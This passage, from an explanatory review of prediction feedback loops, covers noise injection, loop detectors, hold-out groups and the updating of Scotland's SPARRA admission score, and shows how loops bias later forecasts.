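A standard deviation of 0.5 may be realistic for the same query from one refresh to the next, but scores differ much more between queries. If the standard deviation across all queries is 2, the standard error rises from 0.006 to 0.025.

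Most of this variation is predictable, since a query that scores high now will probably score high next time. Wager and colleagues estimate the average next prediction for items with each current prediction, subtract that average, and regress the remainder on the noise. If this reduces the spread from 2 to 0.5, the standard error is 0.006 again. Without this step, the owner would need 16 times as many queries for the same precision.

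The calculation must use the current prediction before noise is added. The published prediction contains the noise, so subtracting an average based on it would also remove part of the effect the owner wants to measure.

### Curved responses and thresholds

Noise injection can also estimate a feedback function $f$ that is not a straight line. For an item with a given current prediction,

$$\hat{y}^{\,t+1} - \text{average next prediction} = f(\hat{y}^{\,t} + \nu^{\,t}) - \text{average of } f(\hat{y}^{\,t} + \nu) + \text{error}$$

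The average next prediction is taken over items with the same current prediction, and the average of $f$ is taken over all the noise the owner might have drawn. Items with scores near a given value, such as 1, show how steep $f$ is there, and the regression joins these local slopes into one curve. Wager and colleagues write $f$ as a weighted sum of simple smooth curves, with a jump wherever they expect a threshold, and the regression chooses the weights.

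The ads team's threshold rule adds 0.5 to a query's next score whenever its published log-odds are above 0. With a noise spread of 0.25, a query whose original score is 0.1 has about a 34% chance of a published score below 0. It would then not get the extra 0.5, so its next score depends heavily on the noise. A query with a score of 2 also gets the extra 0.5 at every refresh, but noise would almost never affect this, because it would have to be eight standard deviations below average to bring the score below 0. If most queries have scores far from the threshold, a straight-line regression on all of them could give a slope near zero even though the rule affects thousands of queries.

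In simulations with 100,000 pairs of predictions, Wager and colleagues recovered the shapes of six feedback functions, including one with no feedback. The estimates were less precise for high probabilities because the simulated data, like many real datasets, contained few strong positives.

### The pilot

In their reply to the paper's reviewers, Wager and colleagues explained why their company needed the method. A search-ads team had a classifier that scored pairs of queries and ads for "shoppiness", and other teams, such as maps and shopping, wanted to use it to decide how to display ads. If an engineer added seller ratings to shoppy ads, for example, those ads would get more clicks. The classifier used click-through rate as a feature, so it would then score them as even shoppier. Worry about such loops had already delayed some collaborations. Human raters had labelled examples only at the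 start, so the team had no new labels to check the classifier against once it was running.

The pilot used the search engine's logistic regression classifier and about 100,000 records from the engine's logs. Wager and colleagues fitted the classifier to half the records and used the other half to simulate feedback over five periods, with half a dozen rules and a noise spread of 0.1. If a certain feature was high and the published log-odds were above zero, a rule increased that feature by a random amount in the next period.

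These rules break the additivity assumption, because the same published score affects items with a high feature value differently from items with a low one. Wager and colleagues chose them as a hard test. The estimated curve fit imperfectly but had roughly the right shape, including the jump at zero. The average feedback was smaller than the classifier's ordinary noise, so they did not consider it a serious problem yet. They wanted to use the method as an early warning while the company connected the classifier to other predictive systems.

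The pilot shows that the method can find feedback that researchers have put into realistic data, but not whether the live classifier had any. One reviewer complained that the paper gives the size of the added noise but not of the natural variation, which makes it hard to judge how the method would perform elsewhere. With 50,000 records and a noise spread of 0.1, one refresh would give a standard error of 0.022 if the natural spread were 0.5, but 0.089 if it were 2. The authors replied that their company wouldn't let them disclose more, because spammers could profit from knowing how the classifier worked.

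### What noise injection misses

Adding noise cannot detect feedback that is the same for every score. Suppose the ads team's software adds 0.2 to every query's next log-odds, whatever its published score. Queries with positive and negative noise get the same increase, so the regression finds no difference between them. The experiment therefore cannot identify the intercept of $f$. Wager and colleagues arbitrarily set the average feedback to zero, so their curve shows how feedback differs between scores but not how large it is overall. The linear formula hides this problem because it assumes that a published log-odds of 0 has no effect.

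Feedback can also cancel out in an average. If publication raises the next scores of half the queries and lowers those of the other half by the same amount, the overall slope is zero. An owner can look for this by estimating $\theta$ separately for each country or topic, but the estimates will be less precise. With 25 equal groups, each standard error is five times as large.

Noise from earlier refreshes can help test the assumption of one-period memory. In the earlier example, each score adds 0.05 to the next one and the feature keeps nine tenths of its accumulated shift, so one unit of noise raises the next prediction by 0.05 and the one after that by 0.0475. If the feature kept nothing, the second effect would be only 0.0025. A regression on noise from two refreshes ago could easily distinguish these cases with a standard error of 0.006.

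The method also misses effects that spread from one item to another. Suppose a query's own published score adds 0.1 per unit to its next score, and the scores of ten similar queries add another 0.03 each because the same advertisers bid on all of them. Each query gets its own noise, so the regression slope is 0.1, but if all eleven scores rise together, the total effect is 0.4. Giving every query in a group the same noise can capture the effects within the group, but it leaves fewer independent draws. With 100,000 queries in groups of ten, the standard error could be as high as 0.02 if the whole group also shares the same natural variation.

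### When items don't come back

To use noise injection, the owner needs a later prediction for the same item. But a bank receives a stream of different applicants, and a feedback loop may change who applies next. If the bank approves people with a certain kind of income, more people like them may apply. Gower-Winter and colleagues designed the CheckerBoard detector for data streams like this.

One way to detect a feedback loop is to temporarily replace a model's predictions with an arbitrary pattern. For example, a lender could divide applicants into two income bands and predict that everyone in the lower band will repay and everyone in the higher band will default. It would then swap the two predictions after each trial, which is a fixed number of applicants. If the predictions influence who applies, the mix of applicants should shift in one direction during one trial and in the opposite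 direction during the next. Other causes, such as a recession or a new competitor, are unlikely to shift the mix on the same schedule.

The detector compares the first cases in each trial with the last ones. For each predicted class, it calculates how the shares of correct and incorrect predictions changed. It then tests whether the changes for correct predictions differ from those for incorrect ones.

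Gower-Winter and colleagues tested a feedback loop detector on simulated streams of 100,000 cases, usually with trials of 1,000 cases. In one set of 50 runs with self-negating loops, the detector found the weakest loop in only 4% of runs. It found a loop ten times as strong in half the runs, and one a hundred times as strong in all of them. Longer trials made weak loops easier to detect because the effect had more time to build up.

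Across all of Gower-Winter and colleagues' experiments, the detector raised a false alarm in 0% to 20% of runs without a loop. They had set the significance level at 1%, so some of these rates are much higher than they should be, although the researchers call them low.

Ordinary drift detectors gave mixed results on the same task. When the live model was creating a loop, ADWIN, which detects changes in the data, did better than CheckerBoard at every feedback strength except the weakest. However, it would also have raised an alarm for drift the model did not cause. DDM, which detects rising error rates, never detected the loop because the feedback did not make the model less accurate.

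CheckerBoard remained reliable under sudden outside changes unless they came more often than the swaps. Gradual drift can still make its results wrong, for example if a cluster of applicants moves from one income band to the other during a trial.

The detector needs a large share of the cases. The detection rate fell from 100% to 58% when a live model that caused its own feedback handled a quarter of the cases, and to 4% when it handled half. The live model quickly made the mix of cases in the stream stop changing. Noise injection can still work at this stage, since a settled score will move if somebody changes the published value.

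Gower-Winter and colleagues also added artificial loops to three real datasets. Their detector was almost perfect on the water-quality and loan data, except with the weakest loop. It failed completely on the credit-card fraud data, where only 0.172% of cases were positive. The researchers know of no real dataset with a confirmed loop to test it on. Using the detector on live cases would mean deliberately giving some people the wrong prediction.

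### Random predictions before deployment

*Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes a test that an organisation can run before it has a model, while it collects its first labels, to find out whether predictions will change outcomes. For each case, the organisation flips a coin to choose a positive or negative prediction, gives that prediction to the people who will act on it, and records the outcome. It then uses a chi-squared test to check whether the share of positive outcomes differs between cases given positive and negative predictions by more than chance would usually produce.

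The coin matters because a good model or an expert would put different kinds of people into the two groups. Patients predicted to die would then die more often than the others even if nobody saw the predictions.

Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the outcome rates after negative and positive predictions, and let $\bar{p}$ be their average. Gower-Winter and Krempl's formula for the number of cases in each group simplifies to

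$$N = 3.84 \times \frac{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

The constant 3.84 is the value that the chi-squared statistic must exceed for significance at the 5% level. If the outcome rates are 20% and 30%, $\bar{p}$ is 0.25 and the formula gives 3.84 × 0.375/0.01, or 144 cases per group.

Gower-Winter and Krempl describe this as the minimum number for reliable detection, but it gives only about even odds. They derived the formula by finding the group size at which the chi-squared statistic for an average result would equal 3.84. An average result is therefore right on the borderline, and about half of all experiments will fall short of it. For an 80% chance of detection, an organisation needs about twice as many cases, since

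$$\left(\frac{1.96+0.84}{1.96}\right)^2 \approx 2.04$$

Here 1.96 is the number of standard errors needed for significance, and the extra 0.84 raises the chance of reaching it from 50% to 80%.

| Outcome rates in the two groups | Cases per group for even odds | Cases per group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 30% | 144 | 294 |
| 10% and 9% | 6,600 | 13,500 |
| 20% and 21% | 12,500 | 25,600 |

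The middle row agrees with the earlier figure for a hospital trial. Small effects are hard to detect because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of cases needed. Gower-Winter and Krempl call effects too small to detect with the available cases the "region of indistinguishability". If an outcome normally occurs 20% of the time, an organisation that can spare 1,000 cases per group has an 80% chance of detecting a rise of about five percentage points, and it will often miss smaller effects.

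One case study used records from ZOZOTOWN, an online fashion shop that had randomly placed recommended items on the left, in the centre or on the right of its page. It treated position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position had a statistically significant effect in the men's data (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87). The effect was tiny and clicks were rare, so the test detected it in only 9% of random samples of 10,000 from the men's data, and in about half of samples of 100,000. The study tests the statistics on real behaviour, but it doesn't show that a classifier changed anything, because a position on a page is not a prediction. There may also be an effect in the women's data that was too small to detect.

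An overall comparison, like noise injection, can miss effects that cancel out. Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge that a significant difference shows that predictions affect outcomes, but the lack of one doesn't show that they have no effect. Slow outcomes also make detection harder, since a bank might wait years to learn which borrowers have defaulted.

An experiment to detect a feedback loop also has to measure an outcome that the loop affects. If the builders of the commercial-intent classifier assigned scores at random and asked people to judge what the searchers wanted, they would find no effect. They would have to compare later click costs, because the loop works through that feature.

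### Where randomising is unacceptable

Testing for a feedback loop with random predictions can do serious harm. Suppose 10% of a hospital's intensive-care patients would die even with treatment, and doctors believe one in ten predictions of death and withdraw treatment. If everyone who loses treatment dies, 19% of the patients randomly assigned a prediction of death will die, compared with 10% of the others. Detecting this difference with 80% power takes about 240 patients per group, so the experiment would cause about 22 deaths.

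Small amounts of noise are less dangerous. If doctors act on a threshold of 50%, noise with a spread of 0.1 log-odds will rarely change the decision for patients whose predicted risk is below 45% or above 55%. Doctors might reasonably disagree about patients between those values. But some of those patients would still be treated differently by chance, so the hospital would need ethical approval. The result would also apply only to patients near the threshold.

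Gower-Winter and Krempl suggest that deploying a model may be inappropriate if an effect is too subtle to detect with an acceptable number of random predictions and no other method can detect it. This standard is demanding because a hospital can never rule out every small effect. A trial of the model's real predictions could still show whether patients do better overall, without giving any of them random predictions.

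A bank that randomised its default predictions would in effect be assigning interest rates at random, which current regulation prevents, according to *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022). Regulators and academics who study a platform from outside usually can't change its predictions at all.

### What existing records can show

Without an experiment, the basic difficulty is that most models always give the same prediction for the same features. Suppose an outcome depends on a feature $x$ and the prediction $\hat{y}$ through $Y = ax + b\hat{y}$, and the model always predicts $\hat{y} = 2x$. The records then show only that

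$$Y = (a + 2b)\,x$$

If the total slope is 2, the prediction might have no effect ($a = 2$, $b = 0$) or account for the entire slope ($a = 0$, $b = 1$). Both explanations fit every record perfectly, so collecting more records of the same kind won't distinguish them. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that the effect cannot be identified in such a case without further assumptions.

An analyst can fit a second model that predicts the outcome from both the features and the first model's prediction. If this works, the second model can estimate what would happen under a new version of the first. In a simulation based on census data where the effect of the predictions on the outcome could not be identified, adding the prediction as an input made the estimates for a new model worse, because the fit assigned the whole effect of the features to the original predictions.

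Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe three conditions under which the approach works. One is that the predictions already contain some randomness, perhaps because the organisation adds noise to protect people's privacy. In their simulations with 200,000 records, a small amount of randomness was enough.

Another condition is that the prediction rule is more complicated than the natural relation between the features and the outcome. Suppose that the outcome would be a straight line in $x$ without predictions, but the model predicts $\hat{y} = x + x^2$. Then

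$$Y = ax + b(x + x^2) = (a+b)\,x + b\,x^2$$

If the natural relation is assumed to be a straight line, any curve in the outcomes must come from the predictions, so the coefficient of $x^2$ gives $b$. When that assumption is wrong and the relation includes a term of $0.1x^2$, the analyst will overestimate $b$ by 0.1 and won't be able to detect the error from the records.

The remaining condition is that the model predicts yes or no, or one of a few categories. The analyst can then compare outcomes on either side of a threshold, as Perdomo and colleagues did for Wisconsin's high-risk label. To apply the result to people far from the threshold, the analyst must also assume that the prediction has the same effect on everyone.

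The builders of the commercial-intent classifier could adapt this method by using the next click cost as the outcome. If the ads team fetches extra candidates above a score of 0.7, the click costs recorded at the next refresh should jump at that score. The method works only if the builders know or can guess the threshold, and it doesn't work if the number of candidates rises smoothly with the score.

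All these methods require a record of the predictions people received. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that few public datasets include one. A company that stores only features and outcomes may be unable to reconstruct its predictions, especially if it has since changed its model. The methods also assume that a prediction doesn't affect the features or other people's outcomes. Changing one person's prediction may have a different effect from deploying a new model for everyone, as with the similar queries above.

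Changes over time can sometimes substitute for randomisation. Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Causal Inference out of Control*, consider a platform that recommends videos based partly on what a user has recently watched and partly on what it recommended before. Suppose two users each watched five hours of cooking videos this week, but the second had watched many more than the first last week because of a passing trend. The platform may still recommend more cooking videos to the second user. If, across many such pairs, viewing next week differs on average, the recommendations may be the cause.

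This comparison assumes that last week's viewing affects next week's only through this week's viewing and recommendations. If the user who followed the trend has developed a lasting interest in cooking, the analyst will mistake that interest for an effect of the platform. The method also needs outside events that change what people watch, and a platform whose recommendations respond to those changes. Cheng and colleagues prove that, in general, such events must occur in several consecutive periods. If all the relations are linear, one event may be enough, provided the analyst follows its effects for long enough.

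## How can the loop be weakened or its effect removed?

An owner who has estimated the feedback slope $\theta$ can use it to correct later scores. Chamandy and colleagues subtract the estimated slope times the last published score, including any noise in that score:

$$\text{corrected score} = \text{new score} - \hat{\theta} \times \text{last published score}$$

In the constant-baseline example, the ads team acts on published log-odds of 1, which raises the click cost from $5.00 to $5.50. At that click cost, the old weights give log-odds of 1.3. Subtracting 0.3 times the published value of 1 brings the score back to 1. The builders publish 1 again, so the click cost stays at $5.50 and the same subtraction works at the next refresh. The click cost is still 50 cents too high, because the ads team is still fetching extra ads.

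The estimate doesn't have to be exact. If the builders estimate the slope at 0.25 when it is 0.3, a slope of 0.05 remains, and the score settles at 1/0.95, or about 1.05, instead of 1.43. Subtraction can even stabilize a runaway loop. If the true slope is 1.2 and the estimate is 1.1, the score settles at about 1.11.

### A simulated year of corrections

Chamandy and colleagues tested the method on 100,000 simulated items with 52 weekly predictions each. The model had one feature with a known weight of 1. Each unit of published prediction raised the feature by 0.3 a week later, so the feedback slope was also 0.3. The feature would have grown by about 15% a week without feedback.

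Every week, the simulated owner injected noise to estimate the response of 0.3, then subtracted the estimated effect from the feature before computing new predictions. Correcting the feature instead of the score also gives analysts a cleaned feature to use.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Error relative to the true values |
|---|---|
| No correction | Levelled off and never went away |
| 0.1 | At first about as large as with no correction, then fell quickly but erratically |
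| 0.7 | Best of the three noise levels |
| 1.3 | Large at first, with too little gain in stability later to make up for it |

The formula for a growing baseline suggests that, with 15% growth, the uncorrected predictions should end up about 0.3/(1.15 − 0.3), or 35%, too high on average. The simulation was deliberately easy, since the feedback was exactly linear, lasted one period and matched the form of the correction.

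### How much noise to add

The noise makes the published scores worse, so an owner wants just enough to estimate the slope well. Wager and colleagues give formulas for the average squared error with and without correction but leave the best amount of noise as an open question. For linear feedback, it follows from their formulas. Let $m$ be the average squared prediction, $v$ the natural variance of the next prediction, $n$ the number of items and $\sigma_\nu^2$ the variance of the noise. Then

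$$\text{loss if ignored} = \theta^2 m, \qquad \text{loss if corrected} = \frac{v\,m}{n\,\sigma_\nu^2} + \sigma_\nu^2$$

The first term of the corrected loss comes from errors in the estimated slope and shrinks as the owner adds noise. The second is the noise itself. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

$$\sigma_\nu^2 = \sqrt{\frac{v\,m}{n}}, \qquad \text{smallest loss} = 2\sqrt{\frac{v\,m}{n}}$$

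With a natural variance of 0.25, an average squared prediction of 1 and 100,000 items, the best standard deviation is about 0.04.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Loss from errors in the slope | Loss from the noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.0001 | 0.025 |
| 0.04 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 0.0003 | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| 0.25 | 0.00004 | 0.0625 | 0.063 |

Ignoring a slope of 0.3 would add 0.09 to the error at the first refresh, nearly 30 times as much as the best correction would add. Once the loop had settled, the added error would be about 0.18, because the published scores would be larger. But for slopes below about 0.056, even the best correction adds more error than the feedback does.

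The smallest loss is ten times as large for an owner with 1,000 items as for one with 100,000. Averaging the estimates from 25 refreshes has the same effect as having 25 times as many items, which reduces the smallest loss to a fifth, as long as the ads team doesn't change its rule during that time.

The best noise level in the 52-week simulation was much larger than 0.04, partly because the simulated predictions kept growing. They grew 15% a week, or more than a thousandfold in a year, so noise of 0.7 soon became negligible beside them.

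### When subtraction fails

Subtraction works badly when the feature still carries the effects of older scores. In the earlier example where a first effect of 0.05 eventually doubles the score, an owner who subtracts 0.05 times the last published score removes only the newest part of the shift, and the score still ends up 82% too high. To do better, the owner has to estimate and subtract the effects of older scores too.

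When a rule applies only above a threshold, the curve fitted to estimate its effect needs a jump at that threshold. In the earlier lock-in example, the ads team's rule added 0.5 to every query above zero, which kept a query with a baseline of −0.3 stuck at +0.2. If the builders estimate the jump at 0.4, they subtract 0.4 from +0.2 and publish −0.2. The rule then no longer applies, and the query is back at −0.3 by the next refresh. If they estimated the jump at less than 0.2, the published score would still be above zero and the query would stay stuck.

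Noise injection can't detect a shift that is the same for every query, so the correction leaves that shift in place. Wager and colleagues acknowledge that removing feedback would require a way to handle this constant shift, and they don't know how the correction would fail if the assumed form of the feedback were wrong.

### Breaking the link between score and feature

An owner can also find the cause of the feedback and remove it. To do this, the owner could give each team a copy of the scores with different noise added. If later scores correlate with the noise in the ads team's copy but not the maps team's, the ads team's use of the scores is the cause. If the ads team had instead obtained its copy from another team, the noise would identify the team that passed it on.

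Halving either the feature's weight or its response to the score halves the feedback slope. The builders could also drop click cost and rely on features that no consumer system can change, such as the words of the query. This ends the loop through click cost, but the classifier loses any information about searchers that the price provided.

The builders could instead measure click cost only where the classifier has no influence. If the ads team agreed to ignore the score in a random 1% of searches, a query with 10,000 ad clicks a month would give the builders 100 clicks to average. If the cost of a click has a standard deviation of $4, the standard error of that average would be 40 cents, up from 4 cents with all the clicks. At 0.6 log-odds per dollar, that is an error of 0.24 in the score. This is smaller than the loop's bias of 0.43, and chance errors of this kind do not accumulate from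 one refresh to the next.

A query with 400 clicks a month would have only four in the sample and a standard error of $2. Chamandy and colleagues describe a standard method for rare keywords, which moves each keyword's average towards the level expected from its country and topic. If the true prices of similar queries differ by about $1, the method keeps 86% of the deviation from that level for the query with 100 sampled clicks and 20% for the query with four. The 1% sample isn't perfectly clean either, because its prices will also rise if competition elsewhere has led advertisers to raise their bids for all searches.

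Restricting access to the classifier's scores can also weaken the loop. If every team has to register before it uses the scores, the builders can ask what it plans to do with them and refuse uses that would affect click costs. This slows down colleagues who have good reasons to use the scores, and it fails if a team gets the scores indirectly.

The builders could also offer the ads team a separate model that doesn't use click cost. A copy of the existing classifier would not help, since it would use the same click costs, produce the same scores and push prices up in the same way. Suppose the separate model uses only the words of the query and always gives the example query log-odds of 1. The price then rises to $5.50 and stays there, so the original classifier's score is 1.3. That score is still wrong, but it no longer grows. Noise in the original scores wouldn't reveal the error, because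 the ads team no longer uses those scores.

Liley and colleagues suggest fixing in advance how people respond to a score, so that the effect of the response is known. The ads team could agree to a written rule and tell the builders before changing it. Doctors are harder to bind to a rule because they need to use their own judgement, and a score that comes with prescribed treatments may count as a regulated medical device.

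### Hold-out groups

Another approach is to keep some cases free of the model's influence. The hospital calculates no score for a random group of patients, so doctors treat them as they would have without the model. The hospital then fits the next model only to this hold-out group, so that model estimates what happens to patients under ordinary care.

The hospital has to create the group deliberately. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) warn in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* that it can't use patients who received a score but no treatment. Doctors had reasons for not treating them, so those patients aren't typical of everyone with the same features.

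In a simulation with drifting risks, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues compared never updating a model, ordinary retraining on patients whose doctors had seen its scores, and retraining on a hold-out group whose doctors had not. The cost of never updating rose as the model became outdated, and the cost of ordinary retraining rose dramatically. With a hold-out group, costs stayed low apart from brief spikes while the held-out patients went without scores. The simulated hospital created the group just before each update, which kept the spikes short and the training data as recent as possible.

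A larger group produces a better model for everyone else but leaves more people without a score. If $N$ is the total number of people and $n$ the size of the hold-out group, the total cost is

$$k_1 n + k_2(n)\,(N-n)$$

where $k_1$ is the average cost for a person without a score and $k_2(n)$ is the average cost for a person whose score comes from a model trained on $n$ people. The cost might be the number of people who fall ill. The group is the right size when holding out one more person would do as much harm to that person as it would do good to everyone else combined.

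Suppose that $k_2(n) = c + a/n$, so that the cost approaches $c$ as the training data grow. Setting the derivative of the total cost to zero gives

$$n = \sqrt{\frac{a\,N}{k_1 - c}}$$

A population four times as large therefore needs a hold-out group only twice as large.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues applied the method to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication involving high blood pressure. Aspirin lowers the risk but has risks too, so doctors give it only to women who seem likely to need it. The researchers imagined a population of 5 million with 80,000 pregnancies a year and a new model every five years, or about 400,000 pregnancies per model. They estimated that the best size for the hold-out group was 10,271 women, or 2.6% of the total, with a 90% confidence interval from 8,103 to 12,438. A method with fewer assumptions gave 13,313.

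These sizes imply almost the same number of cases over five years, 8,172 and 8,164, so a hospital would not need to get the size exactly right. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues advise erring on the large side, because outcomes can worsen sharply when the group is too small to train a good model. They did not have the original patients' data and used synthetic data to estimate how the score improves with more training, so the figures illustrate the method and aren't a recommendation for a real hospital.

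A proof under simplifying assumptions shows how the extra cost of an imperfect score grows with the population size $N$. The cost grows at least in proportion to $N$ if the hospital either never updates the model or retrains it on records affected by its predictions. With hold-out groups and more frequent updates in larger populations, it can grow as slowly as $N^{2/3}$, which means a population 1,000 times as large has only 100 times the cost. The proof assumes that risks keep drifting and that patients benefit more from more accurate scores. If risks don't drift, the hospital can keep its original model and needs no hold-out group.

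As in a trial, doctors who see scores for some patients may apply what they learn to patients without scores, so it helps to assign whole teams either to see scores or not to.

For the commercial-intent classifier, a hold-out group would reveal the constant shift that noise injection does not detect. If the ads team fetched a standard number of ads for 1,000 randomly chosen queries, the builders could compare the change in those queries' scores since launch with the change in all other queries' scores. If the score changes had a natural standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error would be about 0.016, so a constant shift of 0.2 would be obvious.

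### Is it fair to withhold a score?

The ethical objection to a hold-out group is that its patients go without information that could help them, for the benefit of other people. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that the alternatives are worse, because a hold-out group limits the harm to a few people for a short time, whereas an outdated or wrongly retrained model gives inaccurate scores to everyone.

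Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, accept this reply only in some settings. They point out that the usual justification for a randomised trial, that doctors don't know which treatment is better, doesn't apply to a hospital that believes its score helps patients. If the score doesn't help, the hospital has no reason to update it.

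Consent and accuracy conflict when choosing who goes without a score. A simple random sample represents the population well, but requiring consent would make it less random because some people would refuse. Asking for volunteers respects patients' choices, but volunteers differ from other people, and a model trained on them may be less accurate for the groups that are missing. If the hospital system randomly chooses whole hospitals or regions, everyone in one place gets the same care, but patients elsewhere get different care, and the chosen places may be unrepresentative.

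Chislett and colleagues compare two real models. SPARRA (Scottish Patients At Risk of Readmission and Admission) predicts emergency hospital admissions over the next year. GPs consider its score alongside much other information, so withholding it for a while would probably do little immediate harm. The Epic Sepsis Model updates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and an alert may lead to life-saving treatment. They consider a hold-out group unacceptable for this model, even with consent, because the patients are too ill to choose freely. They acknowledge that when withholding a model is dangerous, its errors are dangerous too.

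As with trials, the objection is weaker if nobody has properly tested the model. Researchers can then use the hold-out group to test whether patients do better with the score, as well as to collect training data that the score hasn't affected.

### Scotland's emergency-admission score

Scotland had no hold-out group when researchers updated SPARRA, a tool that predicts emergency hospital admissions. Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024) describe building version 4 in *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*. Public Health Scotland, the national health agency, had introduced version 3 in 2012 and calculated new scores every month using the same weights. Any GP with the necessary approval could see the scores, which cover about 80% of residents according to the Vallejos Group's *Predicting emergency admissions in Scotland*.

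The researchers trained version 4 on the records of 4.8 million people from 2013 to 2018, when GPs could already see version 3's scores. Version 4 therefore estimates the risk that remains after GPs have acted on those scores. If it simply replaced version 3, GPs might stop helping the patients whose risk they had been reducing.

In principle, a GP could act on the score from version 3, then check the score from version 4 and act again. Liley and colleagues considered this impractical and proposed giving GPs only the higher of the two scores. An invented example with four types of patient shows the effect.

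| Patient | Risk without a score | Version 3 | Version 4 | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 3 was right and GPs helped | 40% | 40% | 25% | 40% |
| Version 3 missed the danger | 30% | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Version 3 exaggerated the danger | 10% | 30% | 10% | 30% |
| Version 3 was too low, but GPs still helped | 50% | 30% | 25% | 30% |

The higher score protects the first patient and alerts GPs to the second, but it keeps version 3's mistake for the third and is still too low for the fourth. Liley and colleagues say the method avoids the hazard of underestimating risk, but it guarantees only that no patient's score will be lower than under version 3. They also report that it slightly reduces calibration and AUC. GPs can probably tolerate some exaggerated scores, but planners who add up the scores to estimate demand for beds would expect too many admissions.

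On the test data, version 4 had an AUC of 0.799, compared with 0.781 for version 3. Among the 50,000 people version 4 ranked highest, about 4,000 more had an emergency admission or died than among version 3's top 50,000. This comparison may overstate version 4's advantage, because admissions that GPs prevented count as false alarms for version 3, whereas version 4 was trained on records from when GPs were already preventing them. Liley and colleagues couldn't measure how many admissions GPs had prevented, because version 3 was available across the country.

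The next update will be harder because its training data will reflect GPs' responses to the combined score, and taking the highest of three scores would preserve the exaggerations of both earlier versions. A small hold-out group before version 5 would avoid this, and Chislett and colleagues find such a group easier to defend for SPARRA than for other models.

### Which remedy suits which loop

The right remedy depends on which of the three routes the predictions take back into the data.

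| Remedy | Predictions move a feature | Predictions change the outcome | Predictions decide which outcomes count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the weights | Doesn't stop the loop | Keeps altered outcomes out of the weights, but the model ages | Leaves existing gaps |
| Retrain on outside labels | Works until people change how they use the score | Works only if someone can still find out the right answer | Works if the labels include cases the model rejected |
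| Hold-out group | Works if the owner also measures the features there | Works well | Works only if the group's outcomes are visible |
| Randomised exploration | Measures the feedback so that the owner can subtract it | Informative, but often unethical | Works well |

Freezing a model's weights can cause little loss of accuracy. Liley and colleagues trained a version of SPARRA on data up to May 2014 and found no significant loss of accuracy when they used it with fresh features up to May 2017. Other models lose accuracy faster, such as the paediatric admission model mentioned earlier.

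Freezing the published scores as well as the weights would stop the commercial-intent loop. If the ads team always used the score from launch day, the price of the example query would rise to $5.50 and stay there. But fixed scores become outdated as the items change. When Liley and colleagues used people's 2014 scores to predict admissions in later years, the scores still worked reasonably well after two or three years but gradually lost accuracy.

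Outside labels suit the commercial-intent classifier, but they don't help with averted deaths, because nobody can look up whether a treated patient would have died without treatment. A hold-out group shows what happens to similar patients who go untreated. But hold-out data would be the wrong training data for the commercial-intent classifier. Among held-out queries, a click cost of $5.71 still corresponds to log-odds of 1.43, so the retrained classifier would learn the old weights again and keep misjudging queries whose prices the ads team has raised.

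A hold-out group may not help a bank either. Loan officers who decided without the model would still reject some applicants, so the gap in the records would remain. The bank needs randomised exploration, approving a few applicants at random from those it would otherwise reject. In the earlier example, the model estimated self-employed builders' default risk at 15% when it was 5%. If 10,000 of them apply and the bank approves a random 2%, it makes 200 loans. It should see about 10 defaults if the true risk is 5% and about 30 if the model is right. That difference is far larger than chance would usually produce. When the bank retrains the model, it counts each of these loans 50 times to represent the applicants it rejected.

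Exploration costs the bank money when the model is right, and it can hurt borrowers who take on debts they can't repay. The bank could limit the damage by approving only applicants just below the cut-off, but it would then learn little about the rest. It also has to choose the interest rate carefully. If it charges the 200 builders a high rate because of their poor scores, some may default because of the rate, and the bank still won't know whether they would have repaid a loan at the ordinary rate.

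## Can forecasts and analyses built on the predictions be trusted?

In the example from Chamandy and colleagues, the builders of the commercial-intent classifier meant to use it to compare groups of queries and forecast their growth. This requires totals and averages, which a feedback loop can bias even when the classifier is right about most individual queries.

### Growth that isn't there

Suppose an analyst follows 100,000 queries that people type equally often, and 20,000 of them have commercial intent throughout. The classifier always flags 90% of these, or 18,000. At first it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 80,000, or 4,000. The loop then raises this false positive rate to 7% and later to 9%.

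| Period | False positive rate | Truly commercial | Flagged as commercial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20,000 | 22,000 |
| 2 | 7% | 20,000 | 23,600 |
| 3 | 9% | 20,000 | 25,200 |

The flagged group grows by about 7% per period, although what searchers want hasn't changed. Because it grows by the same 1,600 queries each time, a straight line fits perfectly and forecasting software would report almost no uncertainty. Extending that line by four periods gives 31,600 commercial queries. If the loop settles at a 9% false positive rate, the classifier will still flag 25,200, and the analyst may mistake the end of the false growth for a slump in demand.

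As a precaution, the analyst could fix the group in advance by taking the 22,000 queries that the classifier flagged before the ads team began to use its scores, and counting how often people type them each month. The loop can't add members to this group. But 18% of its members aren't commercial, which dilutes any real change. If searches for commercial queries grew by 10% and other searches didn't grow, searches for the group would grow by only 8.2%. The group would also leave out every query that people began to type later.

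### A correction that makes the trend worse

Analysts often adjust a count for the classifier's known error rates. Let $p$ be the true share of commercial queries, $s$ the share of those that the classifier catches, and $f$ the false positive rate. The share that the classifier flags is then $q = sp + f(1-p)$, which gives

$$p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

In the first period, the formula gives (0.22 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 20%, which is correct. If the analyst still uses the old false positive rate of 5% in the third period, the result is (0.252 − 0.05)/0.85, or 23.8%. With the current rate of 9%, it is (0.252 − 0.09)/0.81, or 20% again.

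The outdated correction exaggerates the false growth. The number of flagged queries rises by 14.5% over the two periods, but the "corrected" number rises by 18.8%. The formula counts all the extra flags as newly commercial queries, then adds more for the commercial queries the classifier presumably missed.

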